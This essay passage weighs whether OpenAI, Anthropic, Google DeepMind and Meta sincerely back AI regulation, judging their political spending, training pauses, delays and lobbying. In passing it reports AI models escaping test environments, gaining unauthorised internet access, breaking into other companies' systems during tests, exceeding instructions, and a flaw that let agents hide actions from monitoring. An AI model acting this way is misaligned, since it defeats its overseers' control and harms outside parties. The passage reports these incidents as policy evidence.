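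The money was not much of a sacrifice, however. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, about two thousand times what it gave. The money may also have bought some goodwill. A New York Times analysis that Common Dreams cites found that the two networks together had spent $52.6 million on seats that were unlikely to change parties, though many had contested primaries. One beneficiary of Public First, Representative Valerie Foushee, co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. A company that wanted influence over a future law, whatever that law said, would also want allies like her.

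Meta's political spending fits its public position. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that the company launched its own committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI. Meta has asked for few limits on itself, so a critic may think its position dangerous but can hardly accuse it of asking for limits insincerely.

### OpenAI's pause in September

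Pauses and delays most resemble the costly act in the Bayesian example. To judge one, an outsider needs to know what it required the company to give up, whether an incident forced it, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm it.

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, which implies that the pause began on about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which may be a slip, since other reports give 20 September.

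OpenAI says the 11-day pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. If leading American developers are usually about three months apart, the pause lasted roughly an eighth of a typical lead. It covered internal use of the frontier models as well as training. OpenAI has since barred internet access during frontier training, which could set it back more in the long run than the pause did.

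The incident makes the pause much weaker evidence of sincerity. Any company might stop work after discovering that its models could get out of their test environments, if only because another break-in could bring lawsuits and investigations. If a sincere company had a 90% chance of pausing in that situation and an insincere one had a 70% chance, the pause would raise even odds of sincerity only to 9 to 7, or about 56%.

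During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Two AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training. A rival that had slowed down in response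 and trusted OpenAI to tell it when the pause ended would have lost those three weeks.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns among its researchers. This is perhaps better evidence of sincerity than the pause, since OpenAI gave up revenue from a model it was about to sell. But OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour, and customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so even a developer that cared only about sales might have held it back.

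### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's delay looks more like a voluntary sacrifice. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

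Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. By METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up, a complete six-week halt would now prevent as much progress as a 12-week halt would have a year earlier. The actual loss is smaller, because Anthropic has postponed only one stage of one model and can keep improving and selling its existing models.

The delay doesn't seem to have troubled investors. Anthropic's shares, already recovering from a fall, closed 15.9% higher on the day the company announced it. The Business Times mentions news of a planned Anthropic announcement about encryption, which may also have helped the price. If investors did like the delay, it is weaker evidence of sincerity, because even an insincere company would have had a reason to announce one.

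No outsider has publicly confirmed that Anthropic was ready to start training in November. A developer whose chips arrived late, or whose training data needed more work, could describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could examine this if the company let them. They would need to see the original schedule and find out whether the computers and data were ready and what the chips did during the delay. If Anthropic used the chips to serve customers or test new training methods, it gave up less by waiting than it appears to have.

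Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. One publicly known case is from February 2025, when the company's safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. Amodei held up the release for more tests, although rivals were launching models and he was closing an investment round worth billions. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the tests took almost a week and showed the model to be less capable than the team had feared. The delay was a small sacrifice, but Amodei chose it before the public knew about it, so he had less to gain from looking careful, although he may have expected to tell reporters later.

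Mowshowitz writes at thezvi that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he writes, circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

Zuckerberg says Meta also delayed its Muse model on safety grounds. By then a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, so the delay has the same weakness as OpenAI's pause. Google's conduct is less impressive. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. In July, Anthropic announced three break-ins by its own models after reviewing 141,000 test runs, though it did not name the victims. A company that reports such an incident before anyone asks chooses to accept a little embarrassment, and it can do so without slowing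 down at all.

### Why support means more after the midterms

Dozens of the Democrats who won in November 2026 had campaigned against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some members see the result as a mandate to use their new power against large technology companies. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

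An endorsement costs an insincere company something only if it makes an unwelcome law more likely. Suppose a law would cost the company $1 billion and endorsing it would bring $50 million in goodwill. If Congress is almost certain to reject the law, an endorsement might raise its chances of passing by half a percentage point, at an expected cost of $5 million, so the company endorses it. If the vote is close and an endorsement would raise the chances by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $100 million, so the company stays silent or lobbies against the law.

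With these numbers, support is informative when it would raise the law's chances by more than 5 points. It becomes uninformative again once the law is certain to pass, because it can no longer affect the outcome. OpenAI's praise for New York's law on the day it was signed is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, while a company's position on a federal bill in 2027 could be much stronger evidence than its testimony in 2023.

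AI legislation in Congress is probably now in or near the range where it could either pass or fail. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so a bill needs some Republican support, and Trump could still veto it. Backing from a large AI company might help persuade a hesitant Republican. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, so legislators who vote for a strict law may face its spending against them.

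However, a company that expects some law to pass may support a mild one to prevent a harsher one. A developer might prefer a 90-day wait to the permanent ban in the Casar and Sanders bill, whatever it thinks about safety. Support for particular clauses is therefore better evidence of sincerity than support for a bill as a whole, especially if the company could have argued for leaving those clauses out.

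Amodei did not soften his demands after the election, which is some evidence that he is sincere, though he has yet to support a bill that contains the waiting period. OpenAI seems to have softened its position, from mandatory national rules in September to a November proposal that gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI observes. But this is only one comparison, and the November proposal is an essay about superintelligence, which need not repeat everything OpenAI wants from Congress.

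Changes in market position are harder to use as a test. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, when ChatGPT had given it a clear lead, and opposed a binding bill in 2024, when competition was stronger. Anthropic's requests have grown along with its business. Both patterns fit companies that want rules to protect a lead. Anthropic's also fits a company that became more worried as its models became more capable, and the two explanations will be hard to separate until Anthropic falls behind.

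### The four companies compared

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it bound as tightly as its rivals? | Unclear; its proposed measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning | Mostly; the waiting period would bind whoever is ahead, but export controls bind others | Unclear; Hassabis's proposed review of models would start as voluntary | It has asked for few limits |
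| Does it back specific text with penalties? | Opposed SB 1047; has since asked for mandatory federal rules | Lukewarm on SB 1047; endorsed SB 53; wrote a weak federal draft | Raised concerns about SB 1047 | Raised concerns about SB 1047 |
| Does it act before it must? | Partly; an 11-day pause after an incident and a halted release | Probably; a six-week delay that no one outside has confirmed | Disclosed break-ins after a newspaper's inquiry | Delayed a model, after an incident |
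| Do lobbying and spending match its speeches? | Poorly; its president funded opponents of strict state laws | Mostly, apart from the October draft | Poorly on state laws; too little evidence on elections | Yes, because it asks for little |
| Does support survive when a law is likelier? | Doubtful; the November proposal names no law | So far, though it has not yet backed a bill with its strictest ideas | Too early to tell | No strong support to begin with |

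Anthropic does best on these tests, but its strongest result, the delay, is the hardest for outsiders to check. Someone who started with an open mind would conclude from the record that Anthropic is more likely than not sincere. The record would not convince someone who started with strong suspicions, and their doubt would not be unreasonable given how the October draft was written.

Google DeepMind is hard to assess because Hassabis, who speaks most about safety, has not controlled the company's lobbying. He may be sincere in what he says about human control of AI, but Google, which owns DeepMind, wrote to Wiener and asked for state laws to be overridden.

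The other companies are divided too. OpenAI's employees objected to a committee that its president was funding, and Meta employees signed the July letter asking for a slower pace while Zuckerberg saw no need for one. Anthropic's policy staff wrote a bill much milder than its chief executive's essays. An outsider who asks whether "the company" is sincere may therefore be asking about several people who want different things. Knowing who approves a company's lobbying and release dates is probably more useful for predicting what it will do than knowing what its best-known executive believes.
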